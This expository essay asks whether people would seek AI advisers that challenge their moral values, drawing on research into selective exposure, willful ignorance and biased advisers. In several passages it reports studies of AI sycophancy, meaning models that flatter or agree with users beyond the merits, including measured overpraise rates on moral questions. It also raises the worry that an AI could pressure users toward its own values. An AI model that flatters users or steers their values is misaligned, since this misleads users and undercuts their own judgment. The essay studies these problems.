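# Whether people would seek AI advisers that challenge their values

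## The question, and what counts as challenging someone's values

People have long taken moral advice from priests, friends, teachers and books. Advanced AI could add an adviser that reasons about ethics better than any human and costs almost nothing to consult. Whether this would improve people's moral views depends partly on what they ask of it.

Suppose Ruth gives a tenth of her salary to a shelter for stray dogs. She can ask her adviser how to help more dogs with the same money, or whether she is right to put stray dogs first. A good adviser could answer either question. But if she only ever asks the first, she will get better at helping dogs without correcting any mistake in her priorities.

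### Why it matters what people ask

Some writers hope that advice of this quality, once everyone has it, will bring people to better moral views. The philosopher Nick Bostrom speculated in *Superintelligence* that moral disagreement may persist simply because ethics is too hard for human brains. If so, machines without that limitation could settle problems that people have failed to solve for centuries. AI developers hold a milder version of the hope. *Claude's Constitution* sets out how the company Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that AI should help people "reflect in ways they would endorse, including about ethics", and could make civilization wiser.

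For either version to come true, people have to ask for correction, or at least put up with it. The worry that they won't comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the researchers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from an earlier essay's claim that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value within reach, so humanity is unlikely to achieve one without aiming for it. Then they ask whether people with power would come to see what is best and want to bring it about. A surprising number of their early readers thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of doing so, under the right conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful, and a small part of their argument draws on how politicians use advisers. Politicians pick advisers who broadly share their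 worldview and ask them how to carry it out, but don't ask whether their own values are fundamentally wrong. People with superhuman advisers might do the same, and MacAskill's short summary of the essay adds that some might deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity, ideology or self-interest.

The essay gives no data on whom politicians hire, and politicians have reasons to want loyal staff that don't apply to Ruth. They won office on a platform, and an aide who doubts it is a liability. So the comparison is best read as a testable hypothesis about ordinary people.

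Current use of AI gives only weak evidence of whether people want their values challenged. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6 percent of sampled conversations with Claude (roughly 38,000 of 639,000) sought personal guidance, typically in the form "Should I…?". Health, career, relationships and money made up 76 percent of these. The remaining quarter included ethics and spirituality, along with parenting, law and personal development. These figures may understate demand for moral correction, because the count left out requests for opinions in general terms. It would include "Should I stop giving to the shelter?" but probably not "Do dogs matter more than pigs?"

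### Facts, logic, means and ends

An adviser can disagree with Ruth in several ways, most of which don't challenge her values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses "values" to mean the deeper principles that guide a person's judgments across many situations, as opposed to a shallow preference in one of them. The table shows four kinds of challenge Ruth might meet.

| What the adviser challenges | What it might tell Ruth |
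|---|---|
| Facts | Her shelter puts down healthy dogs when it runs out of room. She believed it never did. |
| Logic | She holds that every dog's life counts the same wherever the dog lives, yet she turns down a shelter abroad that would save ten dogs for the price of one at home. |
| Means | Paying to neuter strays would leave fewer dogs on the street than paying for kennels. |
| Ends | Dogs have no better claim on her money than pigs or people do, and she is wrong to put them first. |

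Strictly speaking, challenging someone's values means challenging their ends, by giving them a reason to think they are mistaken in what they ultimately care about. Ruth could gladly accept the point about neutering because it gets her more of what she wants, but accepting the point about pigs and people would change, in a small way, what sort of person she is.

These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. Suppose the adviser tells Ruth that pigs suffer much as dogs do. The effect of this remark depends on her underlying principle, which she may not know until someone asks. If her principle is that suffering matters, the remark reveals an inconsistency that she can resolve by her own standards. If it is that dogs matter, there is no inconsistency, and the adviser has to argue that the principle itself is too narrow.

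People disagree about how much of the hope depends on challenging anyone's ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that a good deal of apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may differ over legal euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. Other disagreements come from reasoning errors that a person would recognize once someone pointed them out. AI seems well suited to clearing up both kinds, and if they made up nearly all moral disagreement, people could converge without having their ends challenged. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they do, because people who start from different ethical commitments and trust different ways of reflecting could end up far apart without making any factual or logical errors.

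Moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, can call an end "mistaken" in the literal sense. Others can mean that it conflicts with the person's idealized values, the ones they would hold after much more information, time and careful thought. In that second sense, Ruth is mistaken about dogs if she would give elsewhere after learning more and thinking longer. This kind of reflection can be open-ended, so that any starting value might be given up, or constrained, so that certain chosen values must be kept. A believer who asks an adviser to think through every implication of her faith, while taking the faith as given, is doing constrained reflection, and she may learn a great deal from it.

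The opposite worry is that an AI might press its own values on the user. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead that person about what lives there, or it could present the facts accurately but pressure the person to rank economic need above nature, or the reverse. They count such pressure as a harm, and they warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if its intentions are good. They think each person must discover their values individually. A challenge in the sense used here is compatible with most of that, provided the adviser gives reasons and the person does the judging. But challenge and pressure can be hard to tell apart, and an adviser much cleverer than its user could move from one to the other without either noticing.

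### Agreement, flattery and service

Much of the research on AI advisers concerns sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than the merits warrant. In this research, the word describes only behavior. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that its ordinary sense, insincere fawning to gain favor, assumes a human motive.

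Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that an answer is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user gives some cue about what they believe or want, the answer shifts toward that cue, and the shift makes the answer's reasoning worse, for instance by dropping a caveat or letting a shaky premise pass. Warmth and sympathy don't meet the third condition. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy either, since an adviser that calls the shelter the best in the region is right if the shelter is the best.

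*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) separates flattery from agreement, since a model can disagree with someone while praising them too much, or agree without any praise. It scores excess praise as the praise in an answer minus the praise the user's contribution deserved, given its quality and what one would expect of that user, with a floor at zero. By this measure, the models overpraised far more in ethics than in subjects with an answer key. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9 percent of answers about moral reasoning, compared with 1.3 percent in economics and 0.3 percent in chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 53.9 percent on moral reasoning. The users were invented characters, so the figures describe how models behave, not how real people respond to the praise.

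An adviser can also serve a person within that person's values, without undue agreement or flattery. Ruth's adviser might tell her bluntly that her shelter wastes money, that her favorite fundraising idea will flop and that she should sell the donated van. It might do this for twenty years without ever asking whether dogs should come first. The politicians' advisers in Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison work this way. So do many like-minded advisers, meaning those that start from the same values or leanings as the person they advise.

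An adviser can be frank while serving the ends a person already has, which limits what research on sycophancy can settle. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, graded Claude on whether it pushed back, held its position under pressure, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Ruth's blunt adviser would pass on all four counts. A company could therefore remove all sycophancy from its products and still leave its users' ends unchanged.

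### What people want

"Would people want an adviser that challenges them?" could be about at least three kinds of preference. A stated preference is what Ruth says she wants, such as when she answers in a survey that she wants the truth even when it hurts. A revealed preference is the one adviser she keeps after trying two. An endorsed preference is the choice she would approve of after reflection.

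What people say they want from AI can differ from what they prefer when they use it, at least on everyday matters. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness from AI more often than for anything else. In their own experiments, on policy discussions and email writing, participants found an assistant told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the alternatives. Those participants rated a single assistant and did not choose between several. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

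*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) bears more directly on values. It analyzes a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, then chose among real answers and gave their reasons. The quality labeled "values" (roughly, fit with the user's own) had the lowest stated importance, 54 out of 100. As a reason for choosing an answer, it averaged 67, and it was the only quality to score higher as a reason than as a stated priority. People may care more than they realize about whether an AI's answers fit their values. But part of the increase could be an artifact, because participants could mark a quality as not applicable, and the organizers steered about 60 percent of the conversations toward values or controversial topics.

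Endorsed preference is the hardest to observe. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalizes it with a function D(τ; θ_T), which measures how dissatisfied a person is when looking back on the course of events, τ, given the preferences they have at the end, θ_T. A low value means endorsement. But the adviser may have helped to shape those final preferences, so Ruth might look back on ten years of flattery with complete satisfaction. Later approval is therefore weaker evidence than approval after real reflection, and experiments that last an hour or a few weeks can supply little of either.

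Ruth's motives matter as well as her preferences. Philosophers distinguish wanting to do good *de re* from wanting to do good *de dicto*. If Ruth wants to help dogs, and also believes that helping dogs is best, her motivation is de re, and learning that something else was better would not change her aim. If she wants to do whatever is best, and currently thinks that means helping dogs, her motivation is de dicto, and she always has a reason to ask whether she is wrong.

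The philosopher Michael Smith called the de dicto motive, the desire to do whatever is right, a kind of fetish because he thought good people care directly about things like honesty or their friends' welfare. Bosco (2025) disputes this in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*. Even if Smith's objection holds, it need not rule out the hope for better moral views, because Ruth can have that hope and still love dogs, as long as she also cares to some degree about being right.

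### Four links

For wise advice to improve people's values, four things have to happen.

1. People seek challenge, or at least don't flee it. Two habits work against this. Selective exposure is choosing information that one expects to agree with one's existing view. Willful ignorance is declining free information because it might create an unwelcome obligation, as when Ruth would rather not know how pigs live.
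2. Someone supplies it. Companies decide what their assistants are like, and they commonly train them with the help of a preference model, which learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will like. If people dislike challenge, the training may remove it.
3. People heed it. They may instead fall into motivated reasoning, which the desired conclusion steers, and arrive at a rationalization, a justification found after the conclusion was already fixed.
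4. Heeding it makes their views better. An adviser with bad values of its own could lead attentive, open-minded people somewhere worse.

The hope fails if any one link fails. If each of the four links had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold only about 24 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure is invented, and a link can partly hold, since some people will seek challenge even if most don't. A developer could also build an assistant that raises hard questions unasked, and the question would then be whether users keep using it.

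The evidence on the four links is uneven. Most user experiments from 2025 and 2026 concern personal advice, politics or economic choices, and very few address the commitments people would least like to lose. The results may not extend to those commitments, since someone who takes correction well about a four-day work week may not take it well about dogs.

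## Why people prefer agreeable sources and avoid unwelcome moral facts

The first of the four links is that people seek challenges to their values, or at least don't avoid them. Psychologists and economists studied this long before AI advisers existed, by letting people choose what to read, or press a button to reveal whom their decision would hurt. Most of their evidence concerns politics and small sums of money. A little concerns eating meat, where people may suspect that an honest answer would require them to change what they eat.

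### Expecting to be upset

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel an unpleasant tension, cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts conflict. He thought that once people have committed to a view or a decision, they relieve or prevent this tension by looking for information that supports it and neglecting information that doesn't. Suppose Ruth has donated to dog shelters for ten years and comes across two articles about them, one admiring and one scathing. She expects the scathing one to upset her, so she reads the other. She never learns whether the criticisms were sound or whether they would have upset her.

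Psychologists argued for decades over whether people prefer agreeable information. In a 1965 review, Freedman and Sears found that experiments offering a free choice of information were as likely to contradict Festinger as to support him. They agreed that people mostly hear their own side in daily life, but thought this was because agreeable information is more common in people's surroundings.

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants, most of them students. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion or make a decision and then pick from a list of articles, half of which agree with them. The average preference for agreeing information was d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation, which means people were almost twice as likely to choose an agreeing item as an opposing one. Albarracín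 found some comfort in this, telling the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

The preference varied a good deal with the circumstances. A negative number means that people preferred opposing information.

| Circumstance | Preference for agreeing information (d) |
|---|---|
| The issue touches enduring values (abortion, euthanasia) | 0.51 |
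| The issue doesn't (a hiring decision, a choice of gift) | 0.24 |
| People who score as closed-minded | 0.69 |
| People who score as open-minded | 0.11 |
| People unsure of their view | 0.45 |
| People confident of their view | 0.23 |
| Agreeing information is more useful for the task | 0.54 |
| Opposing information is more useful for the task | −0.39 |

Hart and colleagues attribute people's choice of sources to two motives, wanting to defend their views and wanting to be accurate. People are more defensive when their values are at stake or when they are closed-minded. Confident people are less defensive, presumably because they have less to fear from an argument they think they can rebut.

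The last row of the table is weak evidence that people will seek challenge, because it rests on only 11 groups of participants, who had unusual tasks. Some were preparing for a debate. In a 1973 experiment on abortion, people who favored abortion rights but had to make the pro-life case strongly preferred pro-life material (d = −1.26). They wanted arguments they could use, which is different from wanting to know whether their own view was wrong. Hart and colleagues expected people to choose more evenly between agreeable and opposing material when the issue could affect them personally, as smoking affects a smoker's health, but they found no such effect. One of their two analyses showed a stronger preference for agreement in those cases, though this disappeared once they accounted for how far each issue touched on values.

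The preference for agreement was 0.40 when the opposing information came from experts, and close to zero when it came from novices or peers. Ruth can read a weak attack on her shelter without anxiety, but a strong one might persuade her. If the same holds for AI, then the better an adviser reasons about ethics, the more reason people will have to avoid asking it about their own. However, the experiments usually varied the quality of both sides' information together, so part of the difference may come from people wanting good arguments for their own view.

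Few of the 91 studies involved the commitments people would least like to lose. One study of fundamentalist Christians did, and its effect was d = 1.54, more than four times the overall average, though this comes from a single sample. Across all the studies of religion and values, the average was 0.48, about the same as for politics (0.46) and more than double that for business decisions (0.20).

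### Paying to avoid the other side

Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, tested whether people would accept a smaller possible prize to avoid reading opposing views. They asked 202 Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal throughout the country. Participants could then read eight statements against their own view and enter a draw for $10, or read eight statements supporting it and enter a draw for $7. Sixty-three percent chose the $7 draw, as did 62 percent of 245 people in a repeat of the study. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage did so at nearly the same rate.

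People gave up only an unknown chance at an extra $3. Frimer and colleagues also point out that they had no control group choosing between two neutral texts to show how many people would ignore a $3 difference anyway.

Other studies by Frimer and colleagues asked people how much they would like to hear from each side. On average, American voters found hearing from the other party's supporters about as appealing as taking out the trash, and more appealing than having a tooth pulled. They knew less about their opponents' reasons than about their allies', so they weren't avoiding the other side because they already knew its arguments. Across seven contested topics, including abortion, gun control and climate change, 13 of 14 camps preferred to hear from their own side. When asked why, people said they expected the encounter to be tiring and frustrating, and to damage their relationship with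 the person speaking.

Some of these expectations are wrong. Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019), in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, compared how bad people expected to feel when they encountered opposing views with how bad they actually felt. Clinton voters overestimated how much watching Donald Trump's inaugural address and reading statements from his voters would upset them. Democrats and Republicans both overestimated how much they would dislike speeches by the other party's senators. People made these errors because they underestimated how much they agreed with their opponents. When Dorison and colleagues corrected people's forecasts, selective exposure fell by 24 to 34 percent.

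Telling people how disagreement really feels changed their choices, so part of their preference for agreement must have rested on a false prediction. A settled taste for agreement should not have changed with that information. People who turn down a speech because they wrongly expect it to upset them would presumably not endorse that choice if they knew how listening would feel. The first link therefore looks easier to fix than it would if people simply preferred agreement.

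But most of the preference remained after the correction, and the error may be smaller where values are at stake. Voters of rival parties agree more than they think, so they are pleasantly surprised when they hear the other side. Ruth might be surprised too, if she expects an adviser who questions her priorities to be indifferent to dogs and finds that it isn't. But when two people differ about what matters, they have less hidden agreement to discover. Dorison and colleagues also measured only how people felt about hearing the other side, and didn't require them to do anything afterwards.

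Psychologists still disagree about why opposing views are unpleasant. In a review of the theories, Minson and Dorison compare Festinger's dissonance, the mental effort of following an unfamiliar argument, and naive realism, which is the illusion that one sees the world objectively. They find the strongest evidence for naive realism. People under this illusion find opponents exasperating because they seem plainly wrong, whereas people avoiding dissonance fear that their opponents may be right. An adviser with a reputation for fairness might reduce the exasperation but could well make the fear worse.

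### What people read outside the laboratory

People's reading is much less one-sided than it would be if they avoided opposing views whenever they could. Frimer and colleagues review studies of real media use and find mixed results. In the 1940 American presidential election, Republicans read mostly pro-Republican material, while Democrats read about equal amounts from each side. The Republican figure is hard to interpret because the party spent more than twice as much on the campaign as the Democrats did, so there was more Republican material to read. On Facebook, one analysis found that conservatives clicked on and shared posts from the other side more than liberals did. Readers of online news are drawn to stories that support their opinions, but they are only slightly put off by stories that challenge them, and they don't tend to abandon a challenging story once they open it.

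Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement are separate motives, and the first seems stronger. Most experiments can't separate the two, because choosing one article means passing up another. Frimer and colleagues separated them in Canada before the 2015 election by using undecided voters as a comparison. Supporters of both the left-wing New Democrats and the Conservatives were more eager than undecided voters to hear from their own side, but only New Democrat supporters were less willing to hear from the other side.

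Some people choose sources that disagree with them. More than a third of the participants in the draw read their opponents' statements, but doing so gave them a chance at a larger prize. In the experiments that Hart and colleagues pooled, open-minded people showed little preference for information that agreed with their views.

People who modestly prefer agreement can still see a mix of views, particularly when someone else chooses some of what they see. Editors, neighbors and social media feeds all show people things they didn't ask for. An adviser that only answers the question put to it would do less of this, so what Ruth chooses to ask may matter more with an AI than with a newspaper. Researchers have begun to test directly whether people would also pick an AI that agrees with them.

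### A game with a button nobody has to press

Economists study willful ignorance mainly with a game from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One player chooses option A or option B, which determines how much that player and an anonymous partner each receive.

| Option | Player gets | Partner gets if their interests conflict | Partner gets if their interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
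| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline version, players knew that their interests conflicted with their partner's, and 74 percent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the partner would get four dollars more. In the other version, players knew their own payoffs but not which of the two right-hand columns applied. Each column was equally likely, and players could click a button to find out for free.

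Anyone willing to give up $1 so that a stranger gains $4 has good reason to click and find out whether their interests conflict. If she clicks, she takes B if they conflict and A if they align, so she earns $5.50 on average and her partner gets $5 either way. If she takes A without clicking, she earns $6 and her partner averages $3. Staying ignorant therefore gains her 50 cents on average and costs her partner $2, which is the same one-to-four trade-off that most baseline players turned down.

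Many players still didn't click, and all of those whose interests conflicted with their partner's took A. Among all players with conflicting interests, including those who clicked, 63 percent chose selfishly, compared with 26 percent in the baseline. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. A player who hasn't clicked can take the $6 and tell herself that A may have been best for her partner too, which is the "moral wiggle room" of the paper's title.

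Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same main title, tested whether people stay ignorant just because they are too lazy to click or in a hurry to be paid. They replaced the button with two folders, one to reveal the partner's payoffs and one to leave them hidden. Either choice took the same time and effort, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Still, 53 percent of players chose ignorance, and generous choices when interests conflicted fell from 78 percent in the baseline to 22 percent. The sample was small, with 54 students, half of whom only received money.

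The best overall figures come from *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in versions of this game. Forty percent avoided the information when they had to ask for it, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received it automatically.

The 40 percent average covers very different results. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 published experiments and reports ignorance rates from 16 to 73 percent, with a median of 44. Small design changes can matter a great deal. In one experiment, fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to learn the facts, and fewer still when they would learn them unless they declined. The review also lists studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some where the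 recipient was a charity. *When do people exploit moral wiggle room?* reports a market experiment in which people didn't strategically avoid free information, but some did avoid it when it had a very small price and a small sacrifice would have done the other person a lot of good.

Recent replications have mostly found the same effect. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024), in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, had Americans play the game with partners from either party. About two-thirds stayed ignorant of the consequences for their partner, whoever the partner was. The chance to stay ignorant raised selfish choices by about 21 percentage points among people who didn't know their partner's party, and by about 32 points among those paired with a member of their own party. People treated members of their own party better than opponents when they could see the consequences,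 and ignorance reduced that favoritism.

It is harder to tell how much of this ignorance is an excuse. If a player doesn't click, A is the obvious choice whatever her reason for not clicking, so a selfish result doesn't prove a selfish motive. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, separated the motives by giving the same people three kinds of decision. In the first, they divided money between themselves and a charity. In the second, they divided it between two charities, so the only benefit of ignorance was avoiding a difficult choice. In the third, they again divided it between two charities, but one option was plainly better, so the most likely reason for not looking was inattention.

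People stayed ignorant in 22.5 percent of the decisions where their own money was at stake, 20.4 percent of the difficult choices between charities, and 13.5 percent of the easy ones. The first two figures don't differ significantly. About two-thirds of participants looked at the information every time. Tho Pesch and colleagues found that about 41 percent of the ignorant choices involving people's own money came from people who avoided information only in those decisions. About half of those people were generous when they could see the payoffs and selfish when they had stayed ignorant, as the excuse theory predicts. Most of the others were selfish either way. By this count, roughly a fifth of the ignorant choices involving people's own money fit the theory closely.

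That finding makes people look less evasive than the earlier experiments did, and it changes how we should expect them to react to an adviser. People who stay ignorant through inattention, or to escape a painful comparison, may not object if an adviser mentions the fact unasked, but those who want ignorance as an excuse will object because being told takes that excuse away.

### Pigs, canteens and donations

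The game uses invented payoffs and anonymous partners. Eating meat presents a more realistic conflict, since many people eat animals and also think cruelty to animals is wrong. *Willful Ignorance* (Lusk, 2017) reports an internet survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma that Lusk conducted with Eryn Bell and Bailey Norwood. About a third admitted to being willfully ignorant about pork production. A third also chose to look at a blank screen instead of a picture of how farmers house pregnant pigs, and one reason was to avoid guilt.

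In the British and American studies in *Unpalatable truths*, people more committed to eating meat were quicker to close internet pop-ups about the minds of animals raised for food. Their commitment made little difference to how they approached information about the minds of pets, or about food animals described as unintelligent. They avoided the facts that might have put them off meat, not information about animals in general. A committed meat eater may be happy to read about how clever dogs are but prefer not to hear the same about pigs.

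In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster (2026) found that willful ignorance about farming practices increases people's consumption of meat from intensive farms, both in the laboratory and in university canteens. People who preferred to avoid evidence about these practices responded especially strongly when they did receive it, but within two weeks their behavior had returned to what it was before.

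The strong response suggests that avoiding a fact isn't always a sign of indifference. Someone who doesn't care how pigs live has no reason to look away from the picture. *You Oughta Know*, a philosophy paper on whether knowledge can be a moral duty, gives the example of Erica, who loves her designer heels and avoids information about the sweatshop that made them. She would have no need to avoid it if she didn't care about the workers. So the people most likely to change their behavior may be among those least likely to ask. But the two-week relapse suggests that a single unwelcome fact will have little effect even on them.

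The evidence on meat isn't unanimous. Grossman and Hua describe a 2025 study that tested whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms. The results were mixed, and they showed how much the conclusions depend on details of the study's design.

Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) found that some people gave up money to avoid information relevant to a charitable donation. The researchers attribute this to the moral discomfort of turning down a donation one knows to be available. Demand for ignorance fell by about half when a small incentive favored finding out instead of staying ignorant. Social norms strongly favored finding out but did little to reduce ignorance.

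### What a moral argument can cost

In most of these experiments, participants risked only a few minutes' irritation or a few dollars. Accepting a moral argument can mean giving up much more. If Ruth came to believe that pigs and people have as good a claim on her money as dogs do, she would have reason to cut her donations to the shelter, give up bacon and see her past giving as partly misspent. She might also lose friends she had made at the shelter. Albarracín suggested something similar about selective exposure in general, that people keep their beliefs because changing them "might prevent them from living the lives they're living".

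How much people mind being challenged may also depend on how the adviser puts it. Linh Vu, the lead author of the meta-analysis on ignorance, thinks that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and so encourages them to stay ignorant, though she says that researchers still need to test whether toning it down helps. Even if an adviser didn't scold Ruth, she would still have to change her donations if its argument was good and she meant to act on it.

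People sometimes seek out bad news. Albarracín's examples were a buyer who loves a house and has it inspected anyway, and a patient who likes her surgeon but gets a second opinion. In both cases, the news serves something the person already wants, such as a sound roof or a safe operation. Ruth has the same kind of reason to hear that her shelter wastes money, but not to hear that dogs shouldn't come first, unless she also wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. So the finding that people seek out opposing information when it is useful gives much more reason to hope they would seek advice that challenges how they pursue their goals than advice that challenges the goals themselves.

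The experiments on willful ignorance don't show whether people would avoid challenges to their values either. Players in the wiggle room game generally accept that fairness matters, and by pressing the button they would learn only what fairness requires of them this time. Nobody offers them an argument that they value the wrong things. People might fear such an argument more than the information in the game, because accepting it could affect every later decision, or less, if they feel sure that nothing could change their minds.

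Accepting a moral argument is sometimes no burden, or even a relief. A vegetarian who misses meat might be glad to hear that fish feel no pain, and a generous donor might like to hear that she has already done her share. If people avoid moral arguments roughly in proportion to the burden of accepting them, as the meat eaters avoided facts about pigs but not about pets, they will hear more arguments that relieve them of obligations than arguments that add new ones. Their views could then become more convenient for them even if every argument they heard was sound.

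## Why a person who wants the truth may still choose a like-minded adviser

Someone who doesn't want flattery and would lose nothing by changing her mind can still have good reason to consult an adviser that leans her way. Political scientists, economists and philosophers have worked out several such reasons. Their models mostly concern political decisions and news, and the experiments that test them use dots and colored balls, so this work applies more directly to questions about facts and how to achieve goals than to ultimate values.

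### A surprising "no"

The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, showed that a decision maker who cares only about choosing well should sometimes prefer like-minded sources (selective exposure), even when their advice is no easier to get or more pleasant to hear. An adviser that leans toward an option but recommends against it has probably found something seriously wrong, whereas a critic would probably have objected anyway. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy, arguing that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

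Suppose Ruth joins a committee that must pay for either kennels (option A) or neutering strays (option B) in each of 100 towns. She expects kennels to be better in 70 of the towns but can't tell which 70. She may consult one adviser, which will look into each town and give a one-word answer.

| Adviser | Says "kennels" where kennels are best | Says "kennels" where neutering is best | Towns where Ruth chooses correctly |
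|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly to kennels | 98% | 50% | 83.6 |
| Neutral | 75% | 25% | 75 |
| Hostile to kennels | 50% | 2% | 70 |

If she follows the friendly adviser, she is right in 68.6 of the 70 kennel towns and 15 of the 30 neutering towns, or 83.6 in all. With the neutral adviser, she is right in 75. The hostile adviser recommends neutering in 35 of the kennel towns and 29.4 of the neutering towns, so even when it does, she should think kennels slightly more likely to be best. She will pay for kennels whatever it recommends and be right in 70 towns, the same number as if she had asked nobody.

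The friendly adviser doesn't know more than the others. Across equal numbers of both kinds of town, it and the hostile adviser would each be right 74 percent of the time, and the neutral one 75 percent. But the answer "neutering" is stronger evidence when it comes from the friendly adviser, which is 25 times as likely to give that answer where it is true as where it is false. The ratio is 3 for the neutral adviser and just under 2 for the hostile one. Ruth starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favor of kennels, so only a ratio above about 2.3 can change her choice.

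The more confident she is, the fewer advisers can change her mind. Once she is more than 75 percent sure of kennels, only the friendly adviser can, and above about 96 percent, none of them can. Someone with firm convictions may therefore find only a like-minded adviser worth consulting.

This argument supports friendly advisers that sometimes say no. A thoroughly sycophantic AI would be much like a friendly adviser that said "kennels" in every town, which would leave Ruth with 70 correct choices, no better than the hostile adviser.

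In *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (2014), Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone explain the intuition behind Calvert's result. Acting on a one-word recommendation means letting the adviser decide, so Ruth should want an adviser that would choose between "kennels" and "neutering" as she would if she had seen the same evidence. The paper distinguishes filtering, where a source condenses what it found, from distortion, where it misreports or needlessly hides what it found. A rational person who only wants information may prefer one filter to another, but has no use for distortion. The paper also describes a model by Jeremy Burke in which a source can become more accurate about one side only by becoming equally less accurate about the other. In that model, anyone who leans even slightly to one side expects to learn most from the most extreme source on that side.

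Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, derive a similar result when the adviser has interests of its own. A policy maker gains p + ε from a project, where p is her known leaning toward it and ε is an unknown amount, equally likely to fall anywhere between −t and t. An adviser with leaning a knows ε and recommends the project whenever a + ε is at least zero. If the policy maker follows the advice, her expected gain is

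(1/2t) × [p(t + a) + ½(t² − a²)],

which is highest when a = p, so her best adviser shares her leaning exactly. Take p = 4 and t = 10. Going ahead without advice is worth 4 on average, a neutral adviser raises this to 4.5, and a like-minded one to 4.9. If the adviser's leaning is below −2, she does best to ignore its objections.

But the policy maker may also need parliament's approval. If parliament is skeptical enough of the project, her ally's recommendation won't persuade it, so she does better with an adviser closer to the median member. Politicians therefore have a reason, which private users of AI lack, to hire people who disagree with them. If politicians mostly choose like-minded advisers anyway, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, private users might do so even more.

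In Calvert's argument, the friend's advantage depends on the advice being brief. If Ruth could see all the evidence and weigh it properly, the adviser's leaning would hardly matter. An AI can write ten pages of reasons for each town, which ought to weaken the case for choosing a like-minded adviser. But Ruth would have to read a thousand pages and be able to judge them. If the AI is much cleverer than she is, she may end up just following its final recommendation.

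### When the starting view is wrong

All this assumed that Ruth was right to expect kennels to be best in 70 towns. Suppose they are best in only 30. With the friendly adviser, she now chooses correctly in 29.4 of the kennel towns and 35 of the others, a total of 64.4. With the neutral adviser, she would still have been right in 75. If she consults the hostile adviser and ignores it, she is right in only 30, though she would have been right in 83.6 had she followed its advice. Her policy was sensible given what she believed about kennels, but only because of that mistaken belief.

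Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone treat differences in preference separately from differences in belief. A like-minded source helps people who want different things each get what they want. But when people hold different beliefs about the same facts, some of them must be mistaken, and giving them the source they ask for can leave them worse off.

One way Ruth could discover her error is by counting how often the friendly adviser says "neutering". If kennels were best in 70 towns, it would say so in about 16 of the 100, but it says so in about 36. That is more than twice as often as she would expect, so she could revise her starting view without ever learning how the dogs fared.

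For this to work, she has to know how strongly the adviser favours kennels. Otherwise she might decide that it never favoured them much. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Richard Suen, 2025) shows that even perfectly logical learners can move further apart after receiving the same information if they are uncertain and disagree about the source's bias. She also needs many similar questions, so that she has answers to count. She can ask about kennels in a hundred towns, but whether dogs should come before people is a single question.

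Wing Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, finds that people who prefer like-minded advisers giving brief recommendations will mostly hear their existing views reinforced. This slows their learning, and if information is costly, their initial bias can become permanent.

An experiment with colored balls suggests that people follow this logic only in part. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) told 201 Americans that a ball had a 60 or 80 percent chance of being blue, then let them consult one of two experts before guessing its color. Each expert reported the true color if it knew it and its favorite color if it didn't. When the experts were equally reliable, people chose the one that favored blue in 66 to 70 percent of decisions, as they should have. Few people's pride depends on the color of a ball, so at least some preference for agreement can arise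 without defensiveness.

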